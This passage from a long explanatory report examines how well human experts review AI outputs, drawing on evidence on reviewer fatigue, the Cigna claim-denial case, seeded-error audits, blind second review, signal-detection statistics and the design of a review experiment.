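The researchers then examined the first reader's decisions alone. The odds of finding a cancer were almost the same at the 40th case as at the first, and a fall of more than about 7% would be hard to reconcile with the data. But the share of women called back for further tests fell from 6.4% at the start of a batch to 4.6% at the 40th case, which is 18 fewer recalls per 1,000 women.

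Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that the readers may start with such a low threshold for recall that they can raise it without missing much. The researchers hadn't planned these analyses of individual readers, but with more than a million cases, chance is unlikely to explain the fall in recalls.

The result casts doubt on the idea that experts inevitably miss more after half an hour, but it doesn't show that they can review AI outputs all day. A batch of 40 takes only 20 to 30 minutes, and the readers typically did two batches a day. They examine at least 5,000 cases a year and regularly audit their own results, which few reviewers of AI outputs do. The trial also didn't record the readers' breaks, hours or other work that day.

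In the trial, the two readers found cancer in 0.85% of women when a batch was the first of the day for both of them, and in the same percentage when both read it later in the day. This is only rough evidence about longer days, because nobody assigned batches to these times at random and differences between the patients could be masking a small effect.

### Night shifts and heavy workloads

*Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs* (Huhtanen, Nyman and colleagues, 2023) found no significant difference in error rates between morning, evening and night shifts (p = 0.57), although radiologists who work at night are more likely to be tired. Two experienced specialists reread 1,006 X-rays of injured patients without seeing the original reports, which had missed 67 findings and included 32 that weren't there.

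Earlier studies found more errors in the evening and at night, and this study is too small to overturn that finding. It had about 100 errors divided among three shifts, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. In the evening and at night, the specialists read 93% of X-rays correctly and the residents 87%, but that gap could also be due to chance.

Time of day is a crude measure of workload. A radiologist reading the tenth image of a quiet night may be fresher than a colleague reading the 150th of a busy afternoon. Huhtanen and colleagues recorded when someone read each image, but not how many that person had already read or how long they had been at work. To find out whether its reviewers get worse as they review more, an organisation needs to record both.

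### Judges, surgeons and telephone nurses

The best-known evidence for decision fatigue is a 2011 study of parole decisions by Danziger and colleagues. Judges were much more likely to grant parole to prisoners they saw in the morning or just after a food break. The usual interpretation is that judges tired by a run of hard cases default to refusal, the safe choice that keeps things as they are.

Critics argued that the study overestimated the effect. In a simulation published in 2016, Glöckner showed that scheduling alone could produce part of the pattern. Suppose granting parole usually takes longer than refusing it. A judge with a few minutes left before lunch may avoid starting a case that looks long, so the last case of the session will tend to be a refusal even if the judge isn't tired. Records of AI review could mislead in the same way if experts leave the long, doubtful outputs until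 after a break.

Linköping University (2019) reported a study in which orthopaedic surgeons avoided big decisions late in their working day, which also seemed to support decision fatigue. According to the blog Healthcare Economist, the study found that the odds of a surgeon scheduling an operation fell by 10.5% with each further appointment. At that rate, the odds for the tenth patient would be little more than a third of those for the first. But clinics book appointments in advance, so the patients seen late in the day may have needed surgery less often.

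Two of the researchers on that study, Persson and Tinghög, later took part in a stricter test. *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) studied nurses on 1177, Sweden's telephone advice service, who rate the urgency of each caller's problem on a five-level scale. The researchers used a pilot set of 203,100 ratings by 200 nurses to find fair comparisons, then registered their predictions before the main analysis.

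The researchers compared nurses who were hours into their morning shift with nurses just starting the afternoon shift, while the two shifts overlapped. Calls at any given moment went to nurses more or less at random, so the tired and fresh nurses should have had similar callers. The researchers also compared ratings before and after breaks in busy runs of calls.

The more tired nurses did not choose their own most common rating more often or rate cases as more urgent. Decision fatigue should have led to both. A more urgent rating is safer when a nurse doesn't want to ask more questions. In each main test, the data were more than 22 times as probable if fatigue had no effect as they were if it had the predicted effect.

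This is strong evidence against a large, general effect, though Andersson and colleagues don't rule out a smaller one or one limited to certain settings. They measured which ratings the nurses chose, not whether the ratings were right. A tired nurse could get more individual cases wrong while still giving each rating as often as usual. The study weakens the case for expert review schedules based on the assumption that people drift towards easy verdicts, but it doesn't show that tired reviewers stay accurate.

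### Why reviewers miss rare errors

Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people searching for objects missed a larger share of them when the objects were rare. As AI improves and its errors become rarer, reviewers could therefore miss a larger share of them, even if the remaining errors were no harder to see.

One reason is that people who seldom find anything stop looking sooner, which is the best strategy under the search model. The table uses the model's earlier example to show how the detection rate falls as errors become rarer, assuming reviewers know the true error rate and choose the best checking time for it.

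| Drafts with an error | Best checking time (minutes) | Detection rate | Missed errors per 100 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 | 92% | 0.85 |
| 5% | 8.9 | 83% | 0.85 |
| 2% | 4.3 | 58% | 0.85 |
| 1% | 0.8 | 15% | 0.85 |

A low detection rate can therefore be sensible. But if the error rate rises again without anyone noticing, reviewers will miss far more errors, like the over-trusting reviewer in the earlier example.

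People who rarely see an error may also want stronger evidence before they reject anything. Suppose each output gives the reviewer some level of suspicion. For correct outputs it varies around 0 and for wrong ones around 2, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The reviewer rejects an output if the suspicion is above a threshold t. If q is the error rate and a missed error does as much harm as w false alarms, the threshold that does the least harm overall is

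t = 1 + ½ ln((1 − q)/(qw))

With w = 10, a tenfold improvement in the AI has this effect:

| Outputs with an error | Threshold | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Missed errors per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.95 | 85% | 17% | 15 |
| 1% | 2.15 | 44% | 1.6% | 6 |

The reviewer can tell good outputs from bad ones equally well in both rows, but has become harder to convince that an output is bad. The AI makes one tenth as many errors, but the number that get past the reviewer falls only from 15 to 6 per 1,000, so the finished work improves less than the AI does.

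When errors are rare, a reviewer can be accurate overall and still miss a large share of them. *Diagnostic error and bias in the department of radiology* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2023) reports a radiology error rate of about 30% among abnormal images, but 3.5 to 4.5% when normal images are included.

### Session limits and breaks

The mammography results don't support a strict limit of half an hour. In Applied Radiology's *U.K. Study*, the trial's researchers are quoted saying "examining cases in batches of up to 60 is likely to be beneficial." Readers recalled the most women at the start of a batch, so very short sessions might only produce more false alarms. The common advice to keep code review meetings under two hours comes from practice, and nobody has established an equivalent limit for AI outputs.

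The evidence for breaks is mixed. *Clinical decisions and time since rest break* (2019) examined about 4,000 calls to 150 nurses on a Scottish helpline to see whether nurses shifted towards safer, easier decisions the longer they worked without a break. Andersson and colleagues report that earlier research on medical triage found that urgency ratings rose with time or workload since the last break. They found no such change in their own stricter comparison. None of this shows whether breaks help experts find more errors. Breaks take little time and tired people need them, but an organisation shouldn't assume that a break makes up for having too much to review.

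### Rotation and checks on long runs of approvals

Yu and colleagues and Mitchell and colleagues both recommend rotating reviewers, though neither group tested it. Rotation makes sense if reviewers have fallen into the habit of approving the AI's work, because someone new to the system hasn't yet formed that habit. It won't help if reviewers have too much to do, and a newcomer has to learn the codebase or the type of contract, as well as how this AI tends to fail. The reviewers of AI-written code asked for changes twice as often in their earliest reviews as in their latest, but nobody checked whether those early requests were justified.

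Yu and colleagues also suggest a second inspection whenever one reviewer approves a long run of requests. How long a run should cause concern depends on how often the AI is wrong. If 10% of outputs contain errors, a reviewer who catches every error and raises no false alarms has only a 4% chance of approving 30 in a row. If 1% contain errors, the same reviewer has a 37% chance of approving 100 in a row. Without a good estimate of the error rate, an alarm for long runs will mostly flag people who review good outputs.

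### Mixed batches and second reviewers

When errors are rare, an organiser can mix routine outputs with riskier ones, or with seeded errors, so that reviewers find something wrong more often. In the threshold example, adding ten known errors to every 100 outputs would raise the share of wrong outputs from 1% to 10%. If reviewers adjusted fully, they would catch 85% of the real errors instead of 44%.

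But they would also reject about 37 more good outputs for each extra real error they caught. That is worthwhile only if a missed error is extremely harmful. These figures come from the model, and mixed batches still need to be tested on AI outputs.

There is better evidence for adding a second independent reviewer, though it comes from mammography. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 mammograms that two readers examined without knowing each other's verdict. The first readers found 616 cancers and the second readers found another 82. To find those, the second readers recalled 612 more women, which is six or seven false alarms for each extra cancer. Judging by the English trial, the two readers don't need to work in opposite orders.

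### Matching the workload to the reviewers

If overload is the cause, the organisation needs more reviewers or fewer outputs per reviewer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* recommends setting targets for how many outputs people review and how thoroughly, alongside the targets for how much developers produce. It also advises companies to decide in advance which changes can go ahead without human approval. Otherwise reviewers make that decision themselves by approving changes they haven't read, and nobody else knows which changes a person has read.

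Accountability may also help. Bodkin and colleagues propose regular audits in which the people responsible for a piece of AI-assisted research must explain it to an independent examiner without AI help. If they can't, work on it stops until they can. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. The audits are still only a proposal, and preparing for them would take some of the time that experts now spend on review.

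## Measuring whether a review was careful enough

People who judge a review, such as a hospital's safety officer or a company buying an AI system on the strength of a supplier's tests, seldom get to watch the experts at work. The best place to start is the time log, which is easy to read and can expose a sham review but can't show that a review was good. To show that, the organiser needs errors whose locations are already known, or a second expert who hasn't seen the first one's verdict.

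### What time logs can prove

A 3,000-word report takes twelve minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so nobody who approved it after two minutes had read it all. An organiser can work out a minimum review time for each kind of output and count the approvals that fall below it. The minimum shouldn't apply to rejections, since one glaring error is enough to reject an output.

The average time per review can hide sham reviews. An expert who spends ten minutes on each of ten reports has the same average as one who approves five in 30 seconds each and spends 19.5 minutes on each of the other five. The log should therefore show the time spent on each review separately.

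The best-known example of very short reviews comes from American health insurance. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused over 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. They used a system called PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), which compares the treatment on a claim with a list of diagnoses that Cigna accepts as reasons for it. When the two didn't match, a company doctor signed the refusal, usually in a batch and without opening the patient's file, according to former employees. One former Cigna doctor said that 50 refusals took about ten seconds. The case applies to AI outputs by analogy, since the doctors were signing off a computer's decisions about claims rather than checking text from a language model.

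ProPublica explained in a follow-up that the 1.2 seconds came from internal spreadsheets tracking how fast the doctors worked. At that rate, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours, shared among all the doctors over two months. Even if the spreadsheets had understated the time tenfold, the doctors would have spent only 12 seconds per claim, which is too short to read a medical record.

Cigna says the reporting misrepresents a simple process. On its website, it describes PxDx as software that matches codes without algorithms or AI. Cigna uses it for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, after the patient has had them, and says it automatically pays 94% of the claims checked this way. It also says that medical directors review the claims whose codes don't match, and that a physician can resubmit a refused claim with an updated code. Cigna doesn't mention the 1.2 seconds in that reply, and didn't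 mention it in the four objections it sent ProPublica after publication. But in its formal answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied the paragraph of the complaint that contains the figure.

If the figure is right, the doctors can't have checked the claims independently. The refusals could still have been mostly correct, because a well-made list of codes could be right most of the time without a doctor's review. To find out, someone would have to check a random sample of refused claims against the patients' files. Counting successful appeals wouldn't be enough, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx refusal, and those who do may have stronger cases than the rest.

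No court has yet decided whether the reviews were adequate. Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. The 1.2-second figure appears only as an allegation in the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025). The judge found no evidence that PxDx was involved in the claims of three of the six plaintiffs, but he let part of the case continue. Cigna's plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Hilton (2025) reports in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* that the judge rejected Cigna's reading of this promise, which would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

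The case is still at an early stage. Hoff (2026), in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, reports that on 30 October 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to approve a class of 3 million people. In their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), both sides proposed to finish written arguments on that request in March 2027. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027.

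A long review time is much weaker evidence of care than a short one is of carelessness. You usually can't tell from a log whether a reviewer was reading or taking a phone call with the document open, and even attentive experts may look in the wrong place. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, readers used their full three minutes on the trained models' answers and still approved most of the wrong ones. Mitchell and colleagues describe experienced programmers who treated a coding agent's plan as a faithful account of what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They could have spent an hour on a change without questioning either assumption.

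Logs also become less useful once managers use them to set targets. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of the PxDx cases they had handled. In an account carried by PNHP, an American physicians' group that campaigns for public health insurance, a Cigna medical director said the company told her to work faster or risk losing her job. She reviewed cases that nurses had flagged, and said the files increasingly contained errors that could lead to wrongful refusals. A minimum review time can fail in the opposite way, because a reviewer can leave a window open for twelve minutes without reading it. It helps to record what reviewers did as well, such as which sources they opened and which tests they ran.

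### Planting errors, step by step

The organiser should base seeded errors on errors the AI system has made, collected from complaints, corrections and rejected outputs. The seeded errors should be of the same kinds, in roughly the same proportions, and should include omissions. A set full of easily spotted errors, such as misspelt names and impossible dates, would overstate how careful the reviewers were.

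The most realistic seeded errors are real ones. If a slow review has confirmed that an old output is wrong, the organiser can put it back in the queue under a new date. When there aren't enough of these, the organiser can take an output that a careful expert has found correct, change one detail, and change everything that depends on it. If a draft's dose is changed from 5 mg to 50 mg but its summary still gives 5 mg, a reviewer could catch the mismatch without knowing anything about the drug. Real errors are often consistent with the rest of the text, as when g-AMIE's note left out the abdominal pain.

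The organiser should then test the altered outputs before using them. An expert who knows there is an error and has plenty of time should be able to find it. If they can't, the error is too hard to be a fair test of ordinary reviewers. Someone else should look through a mixture of altered and unaltered outputs and guess from appearance alone which were altered. If the guesses are better than chance, something is revealing the altered ones, perhaps a file date or a change in style.

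Seeded errors should make up a small share of the work, since reviewers may become more suspicious if they keep finding mistakes. If ten experts each review 40 outputs a day and one output in 100 has a seeded error, the organisation will have planted 60 errors after 15 working days. The organisation can fairly tell reviewers that it seeds errors, but not when or where. Reviewers may then take more care, which is welcome if the seeding is permanent. In a one-off test, though, the result may be better than their usual work.

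A seeded error counts as found only if the reviewer identifies it. Rejecting the output for its tone isn't enough, and neither is editing a different sentence, as some physicians did in the simulation that Epocrates reported. The organiser also needs outputs known to be correct to measure false alarms.

### Keeping seeded errors out of real use

An organisation that plants a wrong dose has to make sure no patient receives it. Someone outside the review team should keep a list of the planted outputs, and the software should block their release, whatever the reviewer decides. The reviewer should be told about the error immediately after giving a verdict, before copying the text into a patient's record or repeating it to a colleague. At the end of each day, whoever keeps the list should account for every item on it.

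Planting errors in drafts to invented patients is safer than planting them in drafts to real ones, and code with planted errors should be kept in a copy of the project that can't be merged. In live review, nobody should plant errors in a conversation with a real patient or customer, because that person could act on the error before the expert responds. An actor can play the patient instead, as in the g-AMIE experiment.

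Seeded outputs also have to stay out of training data. Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers can use people's interactions with an AI system to train it further. If a reviewer approves a seeded error and that approval goes into the training data, the model may learn to make the same error.

### How many seeded errors are enough

Suppose reviewers find 45 of 60 seeded errors, a detection rate of 75%. With p for the share found, n for the number planted and z = 1.96, Wilson's formula gives the limits of a 95% interval:

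[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The result is about 63% to 84%. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many errors.

| Seeded errors | Found | 95% interval for the detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 53% to 89% |
| 60 | 45 | 63% to 84% |
| 240 | 180 | 69% to 80% |

Twenty errors can show that a review is very bad, but little else. Sixty are enough to rule out a detection rate of 90%, but not to track small changes. If reviewers find 45 of 60 errors in spring and 40 of 60 in autumn, the measured fall is eight percentage points, with a margin of error of about 16 points either way, so it could easily be due to chance.

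These intervals assume that each error is a separate trial. But if six reviewers saw ten errors each, and some are better than others, the 60 results contain less information than 60 independent ones. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of errors per reviewer and ρ measures how much reviewers differ, from 0 if they are all equally good to 1 if each reviewer finds either everything or nothing. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the 60 errors give only as much information as about 32 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 58% and 87%. Spreading the same number of errors over more reviewers is therefore better.

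The detection rate also gives an estimate of how many real errors the reviewers missed. If they found 90 real errors during the test, there were probably about 90/0.75 = 120 in all, so they missed about 30. The original interval gives a range of 17 to 53 missed errors. The estimate works only if the real errors are about as hard to find as the seeded ones. This is the method's main weakness, because the organiser can copy only the kinds of error that somebody has already noticed.

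### Blind second review

In a blind second review, another expert judges the same outputs without knowing the first expert's verdict. This can uncover kinds of error the organiser never thought to plant, and it doesn't require putting anything dangerous into the queue.

A second review is much less informative when the reviewer knows the earlier verdict. Cigna refused a claim for a vitamin D test from Nick van Terheyden, a physician, and he appealed. A different Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, on the grounds that van Terheyden had no earlier record of a deficiency. An outside reviewer then read his medical record and found the test justified. This is only one case, and the outside reviewer may have known about the refusals, but didn't work for Cigna.

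A second expert can slowly reread a random sample of approved outputs. If they find errors in six of 300, the error rate among approved outputs is at least about 2%, with a 95% interval of 0.9% to 4.3%. The 2% is a minimum because the second expert will have missed some errors too.

If both experts review everything in a sample, the overlap between their findings can be used to estimate each one's detection rate. Suppose the first finds 24 errors, the second finds 30, and 18 of these are the same. The first expert found 18 of the second's 30, or 60%, which suggests that the sample contains 24/0.6 = 40 errors. Together the experts found 36, so both missed about four.

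That calculation assumes that errors the first expert missed are no harder for the second to find than errors the first expert caught, which is rarely true. Suppose there are 20 easy errors and 20 hard ones, and each expert finds 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. On average, each finds 20 errors, and 16.4 of them are the same. The calculation then gives a detection rate of 82%, but the true rate is 50%. Two experts who overlook the same things will appear consistent and thorough. Seeded errors can help check for this, especially if some of them are hard to find.

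The second expert also needs enough time. When the two experts disagree, someone has to decide who is right, preferably a third expert who sees both sets of reasons without knowing which came first.

### Poorer discernment or greater leniency

A reviewer's detection rate can fall because they are worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones or because they approve more readily, as with reviewers late in a session. Signal detection theory measures both effects. It uses the bell curves and threshold from the earlier example of rare errors, but here they describe the reviewer's impression of quality. Right outputs therefore tend to score higher, and the reviewer approves anything above the threshold.

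Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations. The threshold's position, c, is its distance from the midpoint between them. A negative c means that the reviewer leans towards approval. (Researchers who count a rejection as the positive verdict get the opposite sign.) If H is the share of right outputs approved and F the share of wrong outputs approved, then

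d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z, which is built into spreadsheets, converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(20%) is −0.84.

| Reviewer | Right outputs approved | Wrong outputs approved | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried | 90% | 20% | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| Hurried | 95% | 40% | 1.90 | −0.70 |
| Confused | 76% | 40% | 0.96 | −0.23 |

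The hurried and confused reviewers both find 60% of the errors, so the detection rate alone doesn't distinguish them. The hurried reviewer tells right from wrong almost as well as the unhurried one but has moved the threshold strongly towards approval. The change in threshold alone would have raised the share of wrong outputs approved from 20% to about 36%, while the loss of discernment alone would have raised it to about 23%. The confused reviewer has kept the same threshold but lost the ability to tell good outputs from bad.

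Overall accuracy can stay the same even when time pressure changes the kinds of mistakes reviewers make. If 20 of every 100 outputs are wrong, an unhurried reviewer might miss four of those errors and raise eight false alarms, while a hurried one misses eight and raises four. Both judge 88 outputs correctly. The hurried review is better only if a false alarm does more harm than a missed error.

When d′ falls, reviewers need help recognising errors, such as more time, links to sources, automatic tests or practice with the AI system. If the reviewers lack the necessary knowledge, a different expert may be needed. When c moves towards approval, the organiser should look for what makes approving attractive. Likely causes include targets for the number of outputs reviewed and a mistaken belief that the AI is almost never wrong. Reviewers may also need an easy way to pass a doubtful output to a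 colleague, or a rule that they must record what they checked before approving.

An expert who reads only half of a long report finds fewer errors and raises fewer false alarms, which looks like leniency even if their standards haven't changed. Suppose the unhurried reviewer in the table stops halfway. Under the search model, and if false alarms also arise steadily, they would approve about 95% of right outputs and 45% of wrong ones. That gives a d′ of 1.77 and a c of −0.75, nearly the same as the hurried reviewer. This reviewer needs more time, and a reminder about standards would do little.

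To find out why reviewers missed errors, the organiser can show them the passages containing those errors, mixed with sound passages of about the same length. If reviewers spot the errors at once, they probably never read those passages properly. If they reread the passages and still approve them, they lack the knowledge to recognise the errors or have set their standards too low.

Both measures need a lot of data. With 60 right and 60 wrong outputs for each reviewer, the shift in c would be just large enough to be significant, but the fall in d′ could easily be due to chance. If a reviewer approves every right output or rejects every wrong one, z is infinite. The usual fix is to add 0.5 to the number approved and 1 to the total, so that 30 out of 30 becomes 30.5 out of 31.

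The formulas also assume that reviewers' impressions vary as much for right outputs as for wrong ones. If they varied about 1.6 times as much for right outputs, a change of threshold alone could produce both the unhurried and the hurried results. Asking reviewers to rate their confidence on a five-point scale gives enough information to check this assumption.

### An experiment on form and minutes

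Even a well-measured review doesn't show what would have happened with a different form of review or time limit. None of the earlier studies of physician oversight or radiologists' speed varied these two factors separately. An experiment could do so by randomly assigning experts to live or asynchronous review and, independently, to a short or long time limit.

Medical chats would be suitable material. Actors could record 40 conversations with an AI system, ten of them with one seeded error each. The times below, 5 and 15 minutes, are only examples.

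| | Short budget | Long budget |
|---|---|---|
| Live | The conversation appears turn by turn over 5 minutes | The same conversation appears over 15 minutes, with longer pauses |
| Asynchronous | The expert has 5 minutes with the finished transcript | The expert has 15 minutes with the finished transcript |

Comparing the rows shows the effect of the review's form when the time allowed is the same, and comparing the columns shows the effect of the time allowed. The experiment can also show whether extra time helps more in one form than in the other. If live reviewers may question the AI, another group should watch live without asking questions, so that the effect of the questions can be separated from the effect of the live format. Each expert should work in only one condition, because people in Swaroop and colleagues' first experiment kept hurrying after the timers were removed. The researchers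 should also log how long each expert takes, since some will finish early.

To estimate the size of the experiment, suppose the detection rate is p₁ = 70% with the short budget and p₂ = 85% with the long one. The researchers want 80% power, meaning a four in five chance of a statistically significant result if the difference is real. The number of seeded errors needed on each side of the comparison is

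n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

which comes to about 118. This has to be multiplied by the design effect, since each expert judges several errors. With ρ = 0.1, the numbers are as follows.

| Seeded errors per expert | Seeded-error judgements per side | Experts per side |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 165 | 33 |
| 10 | 224 | 23 |
| 20 | 342 | 18 |

Doubling the errors per expert from ten to twenty reduces the number of experts needed by only five on each side. With ten errors per expert, 12 experts in each of the four groups would be enough, or 48 in total. Each expert would need 3 hours 20 minutes to judge 40 conversations on the short time budget, or 10 hours on the long one, spread over several days. The total would be 320 expert hours.

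Forty-eight experts would be enough to study the effects of review format and review time separately. The researchers would need about four times as many to detect a 15-point difference in how much extra time helps live and asynchronous review. A quarter of the conversations would contain errors, far more than in much ordinary work, so detection rates might be higher than in practice. The differences between groups would probably be more reliable than the detection rates.

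### What a report of expert review should state

A reader can't judge a claim such as "experts reviewed all outputs" without knowing how they did it. Any report of an expert review should state:

- who the reviewers were, how many took part, and how much practice they had with this AI system;
- whether they verified outputs, graded them against a rubric or compared them;
- whether the review was live or asynchronous, and whether they could question the AI or open its sources;
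- whether they saw the AI's answer before forming their own;
- the time limit, the spread of active review times for approvals and rejections, and the length of sessions;
- any targets or payments that depended on speed or on the verdict;
- how many outputs were wrong, and how anyone knows;
- the detection rate and the false alarm rate, each with its interval and the number of cases behind it;
- how many outputs had a blind second review, and how the organisers settled disagreements;
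- the version of the AI model, since the results may not hold for the next one.
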